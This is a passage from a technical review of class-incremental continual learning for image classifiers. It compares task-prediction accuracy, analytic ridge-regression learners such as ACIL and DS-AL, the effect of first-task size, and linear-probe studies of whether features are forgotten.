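Kim and colleagues report both accuracies for five methods on CIFAR-100, all trained from scratch. HAT learns a mask for each task that protects the units the task relies on. Sup (short for SupSup) finds a separate subnetwork for each task inside one fixed network. Neither forgets much when it is given the task label. CSI is a training method for out-of-distribution detection that uses rotated copies of the images as examples of what doesn't belong. DER++ is a replay method with no connection to DER. Each cell gives the result for 10 tasks and then for 20:

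| Method | Class-incremental accuracy | Accuracy with task given | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 53.7 / 46.6 | 84.0 / 86.6 | 64% / 54% |
| HAT | 41.1 / 25.6 | 84.0 / 85.0 | 49% / 30% |
| Sup | 44.6 / 34.7 | 87.9 / 91.6 | 51% / 38% |
| HAT with CSI | 63.3 / 54.6 | 92.0 / 94.3 | 69% / 58% |
| Sup with CSI | 65.1 / 60.2 | 93.0 / 95.3 | 70% / 63% |

HAT's final accuracy is 15.5 points lower with 20 tasks than with 10, even though its design nearly rules out forgetting. Its accuracy when told the task rises slightly, so the whole decline comes from choosing among tasks. This makes HAT the clearest counterexample to the inference in *No Forgetting Learning*. The DER++ figures are less certain because its accuracy when told the task has a standard deviation above 9 points.

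Rising accuracy when the task is given is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. A network could forget a little and still score higher. This hardly matters for HAT and Sup, which protect or separate what the network learned for each task, but it does matter for DER++.

Kim and colleagues' results mostly rule out the explanation that task prediction gets worse because each task's detector is trained on fewer classes and is therefore weaker. They score each detector by the chance that it ranks a random image from its own task above a random image from another task. For HAT with CSI, that chance rises from 84.5% at 10 tasks to 86.5% at 20, while class-incremental accuracy falls by 8.7 points. For Sup with CSI, it rises from 86.8% to 88.3%, while accuracy falls by 4.9 points. The detectors improve, but at 20 tasks the correct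 detector has to score higher than 19 others instead of nine. Similarly, if every detector has the same small loss, one of the theorems sets an upper limit on the task-prediction loss that is proportional to the number of tasks, T, though real losses can grow more slowly.

### Measurements of task prediction as T grows

The same imbalance appears in work with pretrained models. In *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer with one LoRA update and one classifier head per task, then tested the final network with and without the task label. Over five datasets, each split into 10 or 20 tasks, providing the label corrected about 80% of the errors. The label can't undo any damage to the features, because the network is identical in both tests.

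The 80% slightly overstates how much of the error comes from choosing the wrong task, because the task label would help even a classifier that guessed blindly. With 20 tasks of five classes, the label removes 95 of the 100 possible answers and would correct 19% of that classifier's errors, which is still far less than 80%. The errors also don't come simply from heads that score on different scales. When Xu and colleagues put the heads on a common scale, accuracy changed by less than a point on every dataset and fell on three of the five. Their experiments keep the number of tasks fixed for each dataset, so they measure how much of the error lies in choosing the task, but not how that share changes between 5 tasks and 50.

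*PatchAdaNet* (2026) reports class-incremental accuracy and accuracy with the task given over 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, for a learner that trains without labels. Class-incremental accuracy falls from roughly 50% after the first task to between 15% and 20% after the last. When the learner is told which task each image belongs to, accuracy stays between 45% and 65% throughout. Much of the widening gap comes from the test itself, since the number of possible answers grows from 5 to 100 in the class-incremental test but stays at 5 when the task is given.

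Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide the longest series, from 10 tasks to 50. They start from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, freeze its convolutional filters and store 2,000 exemplars. For each new task the method does the following:

1. It adds a new set of batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift the activations between filters, and a new classifier head. Together these have about 15,000 trainable numbers.
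2. It gives the head one extra output, "unknown", and trains it to put exemplars from earlier tasks there.
3. It retrains all the heads on a balanced set of exemplars, so that each head also learns to mark images from later tasks as unknown.

At test time, the method passes an image through every task's version of the network, picks the head with the lowest "unknown" score, and takes that head's best class. This makes the two factors directly measurable. Here within-task accuracy covers only the images that reached the right head:

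| Number of tasks | Task prediction | Within-task accuracy | Final accuracy | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.77 | 95.63 | 69.59 | 80.34 |
| 20 | 70.83 | 98.26 | 69.81 | 81.12 |
| 25 | 70.41 | 98.49 | 69.35 | 80.58 |
| 50 | 68.52 | 99.46 | 68.15 | 80.46 |

Task prediction falls by 4.3 points and within-task accuracy rises by 3.8, so their product changes little. A fall in task prediction as T grows therefore indicates a worse learner only if it outweighs the gain in within-task accuracy. In this series it slightly does, and final accuracy falls by 1.4 points. Average incremental accuracy rises by 0.1 over the same range because of the same distortion seen with the perfect learner.

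Zhou and colleagues gave three other methods the same pretrained network and the same memory. UCIR's final accuracy falls from 65.99 at 10 tasks to 43.85 at 50, and DER++'s falls from 66.69 to 52.83. The final test is the same in every run, so a harder test can't explain these falls of 22 and 14 points. The results for the third method, DER, are hard to trust. Its final accuracy falls from 64.97 at 10 tasks to 42.65 at 20, then rises to 47.54 at 50, while published scores for DER trained from scratch are 62.48 at 20 tasks and 59.08 at 50.

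The flat line also depends on ImageNet pretraining and stored exemplars. ImageNet has many classes that resemble those of CIFAR-100, so the frozen filters may already separate classes that never share a task. The exemplars are needed to predict the task. When Zhou and colleagues skipped step 3 in the 10-task run, task prediction dropped to 10%, the level of chance, because the first head, trained only on its own task's images, was chosen for every image. The stability on CIFAR-100 doesn't carry over to similar-looking classes with little memory. On CUB-200, the bird dataset, with only two exemplars per class, final accuracy falls from 42.33 at 10 tasks to 37.21 at 20.

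*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* removes the overlap by pretraining its transformer on only 611 ImageNet classes, leaving out 389 that resemble classes in the test datasets. Its method, TPL, also predicts the task first, by checking how well an image's features fit each task's classes and how far they are from stored images of the other tasks. Final accuracy is 76.53% at 10 tasks and 76.34% at 20, about six points below joint training in both cases.

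Good task prediction may not fully explain that flat line. iCaRL, which has no special mechanism for predicting the task, scores 68.90 and 69.15 with the same pretrained transformer and 2,000 exemplars. L2P, which uses no replay, falls from 61.72 to 53.84. Doubling the number of tasks is also a much milder test than going from 5 to 50.

### The score and the reference curve

Final accuracy on all 100 classes is the score to compare across different numbers of tasks. Its reference is the accuracy of the same network trained from scratch on all 100 classes at once. The reference doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so if final accuracy falls as that number grows, the gap between the two widens by the same amount.

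When a paper reports only average incremental accuracy, the reference needs a joint-training result for every test in the run, so the bound from a 5-task run can't be used for a 50-task run.

There are two ways to train the models behind that curve, and they can give different results. Masana and colleagues start each task from the previous model. Over many tasks, the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found could lower this reference too and hide part of the damage. Training a new network at each point avoids this. Comparing the two would show how much of a decline comes from repeated training alone, with no old data missing.

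Neither reference separates forgetting from a harder learning problem. Cumulative accuracy could partly separate them if experimenters compared runs on the same classes instead of at the same task number. With one class order for both runs, the first 20 classes are task 1 of a 5-task run and tasks 1 to 10 of a 50-task run. An experimenter can test both networks on those 20 classes, allowing only those 20 answers, right after the classes have been learned and again at the end of training. The drop between the two measurements is then a loss on the same test in both runs. The gap between the runs at the first measurement reflects what the network failed to learn or had already forgotten over ten small tasks, compared with one large task.

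## Whether the decline survives when the features stop changing

If overwriting and copied errors cause the decline, freezing the backbone should end it. APER loses little accuracy between 10 and 50 tasks, but it starts from a pretrained network and classifies images only by how close they are to each class average. Analytic class-incremental learning is a stricter test because, in its original form, it trains its own backbone, and its classifier is mathematically independent of the number of tasks.

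### A classifier that needs only two sums

Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *ACIL*, introduced the method. It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the first task by ordinary gradient descent. In their experiments this task holds half the classes.
2. Freeze the backbone and throw away its classifier.
3. Multiply each image's features by a fixed random matrix and set the negative results to zero. On CIFAR-100 this turns 64 features into 8,000.
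4. Fit a linear classifier to the expanded features by ridge regression, and update it with a single pass over the images of each new task.

Without the expansion in step 3, ACIL's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops from 66.30 to 52.99, because a linear classifier on 64 features is too simple to fit the data.

Ridge regression is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights. Let X hold the expanded features of every training image so far, one row per image. Let Y hold the labels, with a 1 in the column of the image's class and 0 elsewhere. The classifier W minimises

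‖Y − XW‖² + γ‖W‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum has an exact formula, in which X′ is the transpose of X and I is the identity matrix:

W = (X′X + γI)⁻¹ X′Y

This formula depends on the images only through X′X and X′Y, which are both sums over images. An image with features x adds x′x to X′X and adds its features to its class's column of X′Y. Because a sum is the same in any order and any grouping, a learner that adds up its images in 5 batches or in 50 ends with the same two matrices and the same W, provided the features never change.

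The sums also solve the problem of comparing classes from different tasks, which replay only eases. The weights for one class should give 0 for every image of every other class, so fitting them normally requires images of all the classes together. Here X′X contains everything the classifier needs to know about the other classes. The classifier can therefore compare a class from task 1 with a class from task 50 as thoroughly as two classes from the same task, although only 1% of class pairs share a task in a 50-task equal split.

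*AnaCP* (2025) describes the update in just this form, with a learner that adds each task's contribution to two running matrices. ACIL instead keeps the inverse, R = (X′X + γI)⁻¹, and updates it directly. For task t, with features X(t) and labels Y(t):

R(t) = R(t−1) − R(t−1)X(t)′ (I + X(t)R(t−1)X(t)′)⁻¹ X(t)R(t−1)

W(t) = W(t−1) + R(t)X(t)′ (Y(t) − X(t)W(t−1))

Before the second line is computed, W(t−1) gains a column of zeros for each new class. The last bracket is the old classifier's error on the new images. Zhuang and colleagues prove that these updates reproduce the joint solution exactly. *TESSAL* (2026) still credits this line of work with "exact full-replay equivalence".

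The learner stores no images, but with 8,000 features R holds 64 million numbers, about ten times the 6.1 million pixel values in 20 CIFAR-100 exemplars per class. On ImageNet-1000, where images are bigger, R is smaller than the exemplars. With 15,000 features it holds 225 million numbers, while the same number of exemplars per class contains about 3 billion pixel values.

A small example shows the cancellation. It has three classes with one image each and two features per image: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). It uses γ = 1 and no random expansion. One learner receives A and B together and then C. Another receives A, then C, then B.

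| Tasks so far | X′X | Weights for A | Weights for B | Weights for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | |
| {A, B}, {C} | (2, 1; 1, 2) | (0.375, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.375) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| {A} | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | | |
| {A}, {C} | (2, 1; 1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | | (0.2, 0.4) |
| {A}, {C}, {B} | (2, 1; 1, 2) | (0.375, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.375) | (0.25, 0.25) |

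Both learners finish with the same classifier, which labels all three images correctly. When C arrives at the first learner, the old weights give C's image a score of 0.5 for A, which should be 0. The update therefore subtracts 0.5 × (0.25, 0.25) from A's weights without using A's image.

### Accuracy from 5 phases to 500

Zhuang and colleagues tested ACIL under the half-first protocol, with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1000 and a 100-class subset of it. These are average incremental accuracies, next to the published scores of PODNet, which replays 20 exemplars per class:

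| Dataset and method | 5 phases | 10 phases | 25 phases | 50 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ACIL | 66.30 | 66.07 | 65.95 | 66.01 |
| CIFAR-100: PODNet | 64.83 | 63.19 | 60.72 | 57.98 |
| ImageNet-100: ACIL | 74.81 | 74.76 | 74.59 | 74.13 |
| ImageNet-100: PODNet | 75.54 | 74.33 | 68.31 | 62.48 |
| ImageNet-1000: ACIL | 65.34 | 64.84 | 64.63 | 64.35 |
| ImageNet-1000: PODNet | 66.95 | 64.13 | 59.17 | not reported |

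On CIFAR-100, PODNet with two add-ons beats ACIL by two points at 5 phases (68.36) but trails it by almost two at 25 (64.12). Continuing to learn features improves accuracy in short runs, but by 25 phases the losses outweigh the gains. Methods that keep training the backbone without any stored images do much worse. When Zhuang, He and colleagues (2024) reran one of them, IL2A, in *DS-AL*, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 65.53 at 5 phases to 21.49 at 50.

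ACIL's average accuracy falls by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, 0.7 on ImageNet-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet-1000. The ACIL paper attributes the drop to rounding errors that build up over more updates. The way the average is computed is at least as likely a cause. The first and last tests make up a third of the average in a 5-phase run and 4% of it in a 50-phase run. If accuracy falls fastest while there are few classes, the mean of those two tests is higher than the mean of the whole curve, so the 5-phase run gets a slightly higher average.

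ACIL's final accuracy, which involves no averaging, has no downward trend. *REAL* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists it on CIFAR-100 as 57.78, 57.79, 57.65 and 57.83 at 5, 10, 25 and 50 phases. On ImageNet-1000, the corresponding figures are 56.11, 55.43, 55.43 and 56.09.

ACIL's forgetting scores are level too. The ACIL paper measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task's classes between the first test and the last. On CIFAR-100, ACIL's drop is 9.00, 9.72, 9.28 and 9.32 points, while UCIR's grows from 18.70 at 5 phases to 26.46 at 25. On the two ImageNet datasets, ACIL's drop stays between 2.7 and 4 points.

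ACIL provably matches joint fitting, so its nine points of measured forgetting are false forgetting, caused by the growing number of classes to choose from. Other networks may have a different minimum, but UCIR's forgetting of 18.70 would be hard to attribute entirely to lost knowledge.

DS-AL extends ACIL with a second ridge classifier, which fits the first one's errors using a different activation function. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-1000 is 67.18 at 5 phases and 66.79 at 50, and it stays level up to 500 phases, where each phase after the first adds a single class.

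Five hundred updates that leave accuracy unchanged rule out one version of the damage account, in which each extra round lowers accuracy simply because it is another round. Methods that do decline must lose accuracy through something else that varies with the number of tasks: changes to the features, a classifier trained on only a few exemplars of old classes, or a smaller first task. ACIL can't separate the effects of the first two because it removes both, by stopping the feature drift and giving the classifier every missing comparison between classes.

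ACIL is "identical to joint learning" in the sense that it matches a ridge classifier trained on all the data at once, on top of the same frozen features. That is different from matching a jointly trained network. Rebuffi and colleagues got 68.6% from a 32-layer network trained jointly on all of CIFAR-100, about 11 points above ACIL's final accuracy. The gap is approximate because the training recipes differ. It is the same at 5 phases and at 50, so a plot of accuracy against the number of tasks doesn't show it.

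### The first task sets the level

Almost all of the gap is in the later classes. The DS-AL paper splits final accuracy between the half of the classes used to train the backbone and the half that came later. With only the main classifier, which works like ACIL, accuracy is 75.48% on the first half and 36.61% on the second. The mean of the two matches the 5-phase ImageNet-1000 result. Adding the second classifier raises accuracy on the second half to 43.56% and lowers it on the first half to 72.79%. Even with both classifiers, the network is much worse at recognising classes that arrived after the freeze, and its accuracy on them is the same however many phases they arrived in.

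Better training in the first task raises accuracy at every phase count. REAL trains one backbone with labels and another without, teaching the second to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. It then distils the first into the second. With ResNet-32, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 60.28% at 5 phases and 60.05% at 50, more than two points above ACIL in both cases.

In the REAL paper, the backbone that fits the first task's classes better does worse on classes it wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning the label-free backbone on the first task's labels alone gives 81.94% on those classes and 61.66% at the end of the run, while distilling from the labelled backbone alone gives 78.56% and 63.67%.

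All these runs begin with half the dataset. Under equal splits the first task shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and a frozen backbone then has very little to work with. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025), in *EFC++*, tested both situations with ResNet-18, no exemplars and five class orders. Two of their methods freeze the backbone after the first task. FeCAM classifies by distance to each class's average, adjusted for how that class's features vary, and FeTrIL trains a linear classifier on simulated features of old classes. EFC++, their own method, keeps training the backbone but penalises changes in the directions that matter most to old classes. These are final accuracies on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

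| First task | Later tasks | FeCAM (frozen) | FeTrIL (frozen) | EFC++ (trained throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes | 10 of 5 classes | 62.13 | 56.79 | 62.15 |
| 40 classes | 20 of 3 classes | 58.74 | 52.61 | 57.55 |
| 10 classes | 9 of 10 classes | 37.63 | 34.94 | 47.52 |
| 5 classes | 19 of 5 classes | 23.82 | 23.28 | 33.71 |

Freezing the features loses no accuracy relative to EFC++ when the first task has 50 classes, but loses ten points when it has 10. FeCAM and EFC++ both drop 13.8 points when the number of equal tasks rises from 10 to 20, so freezing lowers accuracy without reducing the decline. DS-AL does no better than FeCAM with equal tasks. Its final accuracy under ten equal tasks is 36.83% in the same paper, compared with about 58% under the half-first protocol.

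On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the accuracy of FeCAM, a frozen learner, depends heavily on the size of the first task but not visibly on the number of steps. When the first task has 100 classes, FeCAM scores 50.77 if the remaining 100 arrive in 10 steps and 50.73 if they arrive in 20. When the classes are split equally, going from 10 tasks to 20 cuts the first task from 20 classes to 10, and the score falls from 30.79 to 25.36.

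Magistri and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on between 10 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100, froze it, and fitted a new classifier to all 100 classes. Accuracy fell much further below that of joint training when the backbone was trained on 10 classes than when it was trained on 50. Their equal splits go up to only 20 tasks. With 50 tasks, the first would contain two classes, and a backbone trained on only those would probably do worse still.

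### Pretraining in place of a large first task

A pretrained backbone removes this dependence because its features are learned before the run starts. *CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) tests ACIL and DS-AL with a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained without labels, and splits CIFAR-100 into equal tasks. ACIL's final accuracy is 67.11% at 10 tasks and 66.76% at 20, and DS-AL's is 67.43% and 67.05%. At 10 tasks, DS-AL scores about 30 points higher than it did from scratch, and the fall from 10 to 20 tasks shrinks to under 0.4 points for both methods.

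Further training still helps a little. TagFex, which starts from pretrained weights and keeps adapting them, reaches 69.30 at 10 tasks and 67.83 at 20. Its lead over ACIL shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.1 as the tasks get smaller. CIFNet, the paper's own method, skips the random expansion and ends at 59.57 and 59.26, just as flat as ACIL but more than seven points lower.

Many methods, like APER, tune a pretrained network on the first task and then freeze it. In their 2026 work on analytic learning, Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with a ViT-B/16, followed by a random expansion to 8,192 features and a ridge classifier. The final accuracies are:

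| Tuning on the first task | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.61 | 84.64 | 70.12 | 69.95 |
| Adapters | 90.80 | 89.39 | 77.78 | 76.17 |
| LoRA | 90.62 | 3.36 | 78.90 | 77.27 |
| Prompts | 71.25 | 48.12 | 68.63 | 70.93 |

The untuned network's accuracy stays the same as the number of tasks grows, which follows from the algebra. Adapters raise accuracy by about five to eight points, but their accuracy is 1.4 to 1.6 points lower in the longer run because the first task they learn from is half the size. This drop occurs without any forgetting.

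Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's collapse on CIFAR-100 to the network specialising too narrowly on its first five classes. But a network that recognised only those five classes would score about 5%, and this one scored 3.36%. LoRA did not collapse on ImageNet-R, where the first task had ten classes. The collapse looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of how much freezing reduces accuracy, though prompt tuning also loses 23 points on the same split.

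### Changing the features without losing the sums

Training the backbone further could improve poor features, but it breaks the derivation. X′X adds up products of features from the old backbone. Once the backbone changes, the stored sums describe features it no longer produces, and the learner has no old images to recompute them from. Zhao and colleagues call this "Gram Matrix Inconsistency", after the usual name for X′X, and they call the opposite failure, poor features from a frozen backbone, "representation rigidity".

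They describe rigidity with a lower bound on error. A classifier's error on a new task is at least the part of the right answer that its frozen features can't express. The bound is nearly a definition, and as stated it leaves out the random expansion, which lets the classifier fit more than the original features span. It gives a reason to expect frozen features to reduce accuracy, but not by how much.

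Their own method, VILA, stays frozen after the first task and widens the features instead. It joins a ViT with adapters, tuned on the first task, to an untouched CLIP network, and scales both sets of features to the same length before expanding them. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to rescore the most likely classes. Final accuracy on ImageNet-R is 85.28 at 20 tasks and 84.20 at 40, against 71.83 and 71.70 for RanPAC, an earlier analytic method. VILA's accuracy is again higher and almost as flat, but it has to run two networks at test time. The authors accept that freezing after the first task may work badly if the images in the stream change drastically in kind.

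Hartley, Surio and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *SPARCL*, that analytic methods forget even though their solution is exact. All classes share the same inverse matrix, so new images change the weights of old classes, as happened to A's weights in the example above. If the old images have a total strength of s in some direction of feature space, the classifier scales its response in that direction by 1/(s + γ). When new images add strength d in the same direction, the factor shrinks to 1/(s + d + γ), and the scores of old classes shrink with it.

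The algebra is right, but "forgetting" is a poor name for the result. Fitting a classifier to all the data at once would give exactly the same weights, so the shift moves old classes to where joint fitting would have put them. To prevent this shift, Hartley and colleagues fix the old classes' weights along the strongest directions and update only the rest. This loses the equivalence with joint fitting, so the outcome can again depend on how the classes are split into tasks. Their reported gains also deserve caution, because the appendix heads its reproducibility checklist "for Real Runs", which leaves it unclear whether the published scores come from completed experiments.

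Another approach lets the backbone learn and tries to translate the sums. *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes a method, DPCR, that does the following for each task:

1. It trains the backbone on the new images.
2. It passes those images through the old and new backbones and estimates a linear map from the old features to the new ones.
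3. It adapts the map to each old class and applies it to that class's stored statistics.
4. It solves the ridge regression again with the translated statistics.

The map is estimated from images of new classes, so it only approximates how the features of old classes moved. The statistics of a class from the first task pass through 4 such maps in a run of 5 tasks and through 49 in a run of 50. The number of tasks therefore matters again when the features are allowed to change, because each map adds error.

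## Whether old knowledge is erased, misread by the classifier or never well learned

When the backbone keeps training, a low final score can come from erased features, from a classifier that misreads intact ones, or from classes the network never learned well. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but a second measurement on the same network can help.

### Refitting the classifier

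The standard measurement is the linear probe. An experimenter freezes the backbone, discards its classifier, trains a new linear one on all the training images, old classes included, and tests again. A learner in the field could not do this, because it no longer has the old images. The refitted accuracy estimates how good the features are when a well-fitted classifier reads them, and it divides the shortfall into two parts:

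joint − final = (refitted − final) + (joint − refitted)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost in the classifier, and the second is the accuracy lost because the features lack information that training either erased or never taught the network.

A classifier can misread good features because its old weight vectors no longer match the changed backbone, or because of task-recency bias, the tendency to predict the newest classes. This bias can lower accuracy more when there are more tasks. A network that always picks a class from the newest task can score at most 20% after 5 tasks and 2% after 50, even if every old feature is intact.

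### Backbones that barely change after the first task

Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, refitted the classifiers of published methods on the full ImageNet-1000 training set. Each method had trained a ResNet-18 on 500 classes and then on five groups of 100, with 20 exemplars per class. Joint training reaches 70.8%. The last two columns apply the formula above to their accuracies:

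| Method | Final accuracy | Refitted, after first task | Refitted, at the end | Lost in the classifier | Missing from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.5 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| iCaRL | 17.2 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 36.7 | 16.9 |
| UCIR | 41.0 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| AANet | 43.3 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| SSIL | 59.8 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| PODNet | 58.6 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
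| AFC | 59.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| DER without pruning | 63.8 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

AANet, applied here on top of UCIR, combines a stable branch and a fast-changing branch in each block of the network. SSIL treats the scores of old and new classes separately during training to reduce the recency bias.

The five methods from UCIR to AFC in the table finish with features about as good as those they had after the first 500 classes. They erased almost nothing but also gained almost nothing from the other 500 classes, while joint training gained 10.4 points. The seven or eight points they are missing are therefore knowledge they never acquired. Plain fine-tuning made the features 8.2 points worse and also missed the 10.4 points they could have gained.

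These five methods have features of nearly equal quality, yet their final accuracies range from 41.0% to 59.8%, so the classifier accounts for nearly all the difference. Some of that difference may come from the code, because Kim and Han took their trained iCaRL, UCIR and AANet models from another project, and those are the three published methods that lose a lot of accuracy through the classifier.

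AFC's refitted accuracy stays nearly flat on every group of classes, both before and after the model trains on that group, so its unchanged total is not the result of gains on some classes cancelling losses on others. UCIR and AANet improve a little on each group as they train on it and then lose the gain. To show how little the later training contributes, Kim and Han froze a backbone after the first 500 classes and trained only new classifier weights, for about ten epochs per step and with no exemplars. The frozen model reached 60.5%, higher than every method in the table except DER.

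The trends were similar when the second half of the classes arrived in ten steps of 50. With ten equal tasks of 100 classes, however, AFC's refitted accuracy rose only from 42.1% to 48.8%, while joint training reached 70.8% and DER 64.8%. AFC's features were therefore 22 points short of joint training, compared with 8 points when the first task had 500 classes.

### A refitted classifier on ten equal tasks

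In *DER*, Yan and colleagues ran a related test on CIFAR-100 with ten equal tasks. After each task they refitted the classifier on every image seen so far. They then measured accuracy on each earlier task while letting the network choose only among that task's ten classes. The test for a given task never changes, so a fall means that the features have become less useful for those classes. They also compared each method's accuracy on a newly learned task with that of a fresh network, trained on the same new images and exemplars without distillation. Both results are in points:

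| Method | Change on earlier tasks | New task, compared with a fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | −4.14 | −4.91 |
| UCIR | −8.52 | −5.56 |
| BiC | −3.40 | −0.17 |
| WA | −3.18 | +0.82 |
| PODNet | −16.27 | −5.58 |
| DER | +1.36 | +1.49 |

The losses on earlier tasks are probably larger by the end of the run than these figures suggest, because the score averages over every stage and includes the newest task, which the model has had no time to forget. DER gains because each new extractor adds features that also help with old classes.

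PODNet's features degrade the most here, although Kim and Han found them almost unchanged. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different datasets and different first-task sizes (10 classes here, 500 in Kim and Han). Feature loss therefore depends on the experimental setup as well as the method, and probe results from runs that start with half the classes are weak evidence about runs that split the classes equally.

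Only about a quarter of DER's shortfall from the joint-training bound comes from its classifier having too few old images. When Yan and colleagues retrained the classifier on all the old images instead of the exemplars, average incremental accuracy rose from 74.64 to 76.14. The bound is 80.41.

### Do features survive, or does the network relearn them?

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used linear probes to argue that features forget much less than accuracy suggests. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes and supplied the task at test time, so the network chose among ten classes. These are accuracies on the first task:

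| Method | Just after learning it | After ten tasks | After ten tasks, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF (distillation, no stored images) | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the first task by 61 points, and a new classifier recovers 44 of them. A bias towards newer tasks can't explain those 44 points, because the test excludes the classes of other tasks. Most of the loss comes from old classifier weights that no longer match the features. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) found the same main cause of lost accuracy, also on ten CIFAR-100 tasks.

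Davari and colleagues then tested 20 tasks of MiniImageNet and 200 five-class tasks from a low-resolution ImageNet. The refitted accuracy of plain fine-tuning on the first task stayed fairly level over the 20 tasks, and late in the 200-task run it caught up with LwF's. They left the class-incremental setting for later work.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, dispute the conclusion. A probe can score well on a task the network has never trained on, because general features such as edges and textures help with most photographs. They therefore measure forgetting against what the network gained from the task:

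relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

In a hypothetical task with five classes, the probe scores 60% before the network trains on the task, 80% just after and 62% at the end of the run. The network's own classifier goes from 20%, which is chance, to 80% and back to 20%. Probe accuracy falls by 18 points and classifier accuracy by 60, but these losses are 90% and 100% of what each gained from training on the task.

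Hess and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned a network on 19 tasks of five MiniImageNet classes. On all but the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained, much as the network's outputs did. They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after that task, the first network scored 12 to 23 points higher on the probe. By the end of the run, the gap had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, so almost everything the probe could still find could be learned from the other tasks.

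Anthes and colleagues had considered this objection and answered that general features can't explain all of the probe accuracy, because it jumps when the network trains on a task. Hess and colleagues found the same jump, but it then disappeared.

Davari's and Hess's measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is over what to compare them with. A refitted classifier can use a general feature no matter which task taught it, so Davari's figures are the right ones for estimating how much accuracy a better classifier could recover. They are poor evidence that the network still holds what a particular task taught it, and the experiment with a left-out task is much stronger evidence for that.

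Hess and colleagues also estimated how much the loss of features lowers accuracy. They saved a copy of the fine-tuned network after every task and trained a probe on the features of all the copies together, an approach close to DER. On a task outside the sequence, this ensemble scored 36.5 points above an untrained network, and the single fine-tuned network scored 24.9 points above it. Both had learned in the same way, so the gap comes from forgetting. The conclusion held when they compressed the ensemble's features. Replaying 20 images per class gave a gain of 24.7 points, no better than plain fine-tuning, while LwF reached 32.1.

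### Tests from 2026: single concepts and a few reminders

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for forgetting at a finer scale than whole classes. Their procedure is:

1. After the network learns a task, train a sparse autoencoder on its features. This is a small network that re-expresses the features as a large set of units, few of which are active for any one image. Each unit tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern, so the authors treat it as a "concept".
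2. After later tasks, pass the old images through the changed backbone and find the concepts that no longer activate.
3. Fit a linear map from the new features back to the old ones and see which concepts reappear.
4. For the others, train a classifier to predict from the new features whether the concept was originally active.

They count a concept as lost only if it doesn't reappear and the classifier in step 4 has an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of zero. They tested four methods on two tasks of CIFAR-10 and on two and ten tasks of Tiny-ImageNet, and found no lost concepts. That is a weak result, because correctly identifying the concept in a single image is enough to raise the F1 score above zero.

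The trend over the ten-task run is more informative. The share of inactive concepts grew as the network learned more tasks, and the linear map recovered many of them. Concepts became harder to predict with each further task under plain fine-tuning and the replay method DER++, but stayed almost as easy to predict under LwF. DER++ still had the best accuracy over the ten tasks, so a method can preserve its outputs better than its features. Hess and colleagues' objection applies to these results too, since a network that never trained on the task might contain many of the same patterns.

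*Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a network recovers an old task. They split CIFAR-100 into 10 tasks of ten classes and 20 tasks of five, trained a ResNet-18 with several methods, and saved it after every task. Before testing a saved network on a task, they gave it 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 training examples and took ten gradient steps on them. As in the other probing studies, the test specified which task each image came from.

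With no examples, plain fine-tuning was often close to chance on old tasks. With five, its accuracy came close to that of the methods that had replayed old images throughout training. After ten examples, MER was the only method whose accuracy on old tasks got worse as the 20-task run went on.

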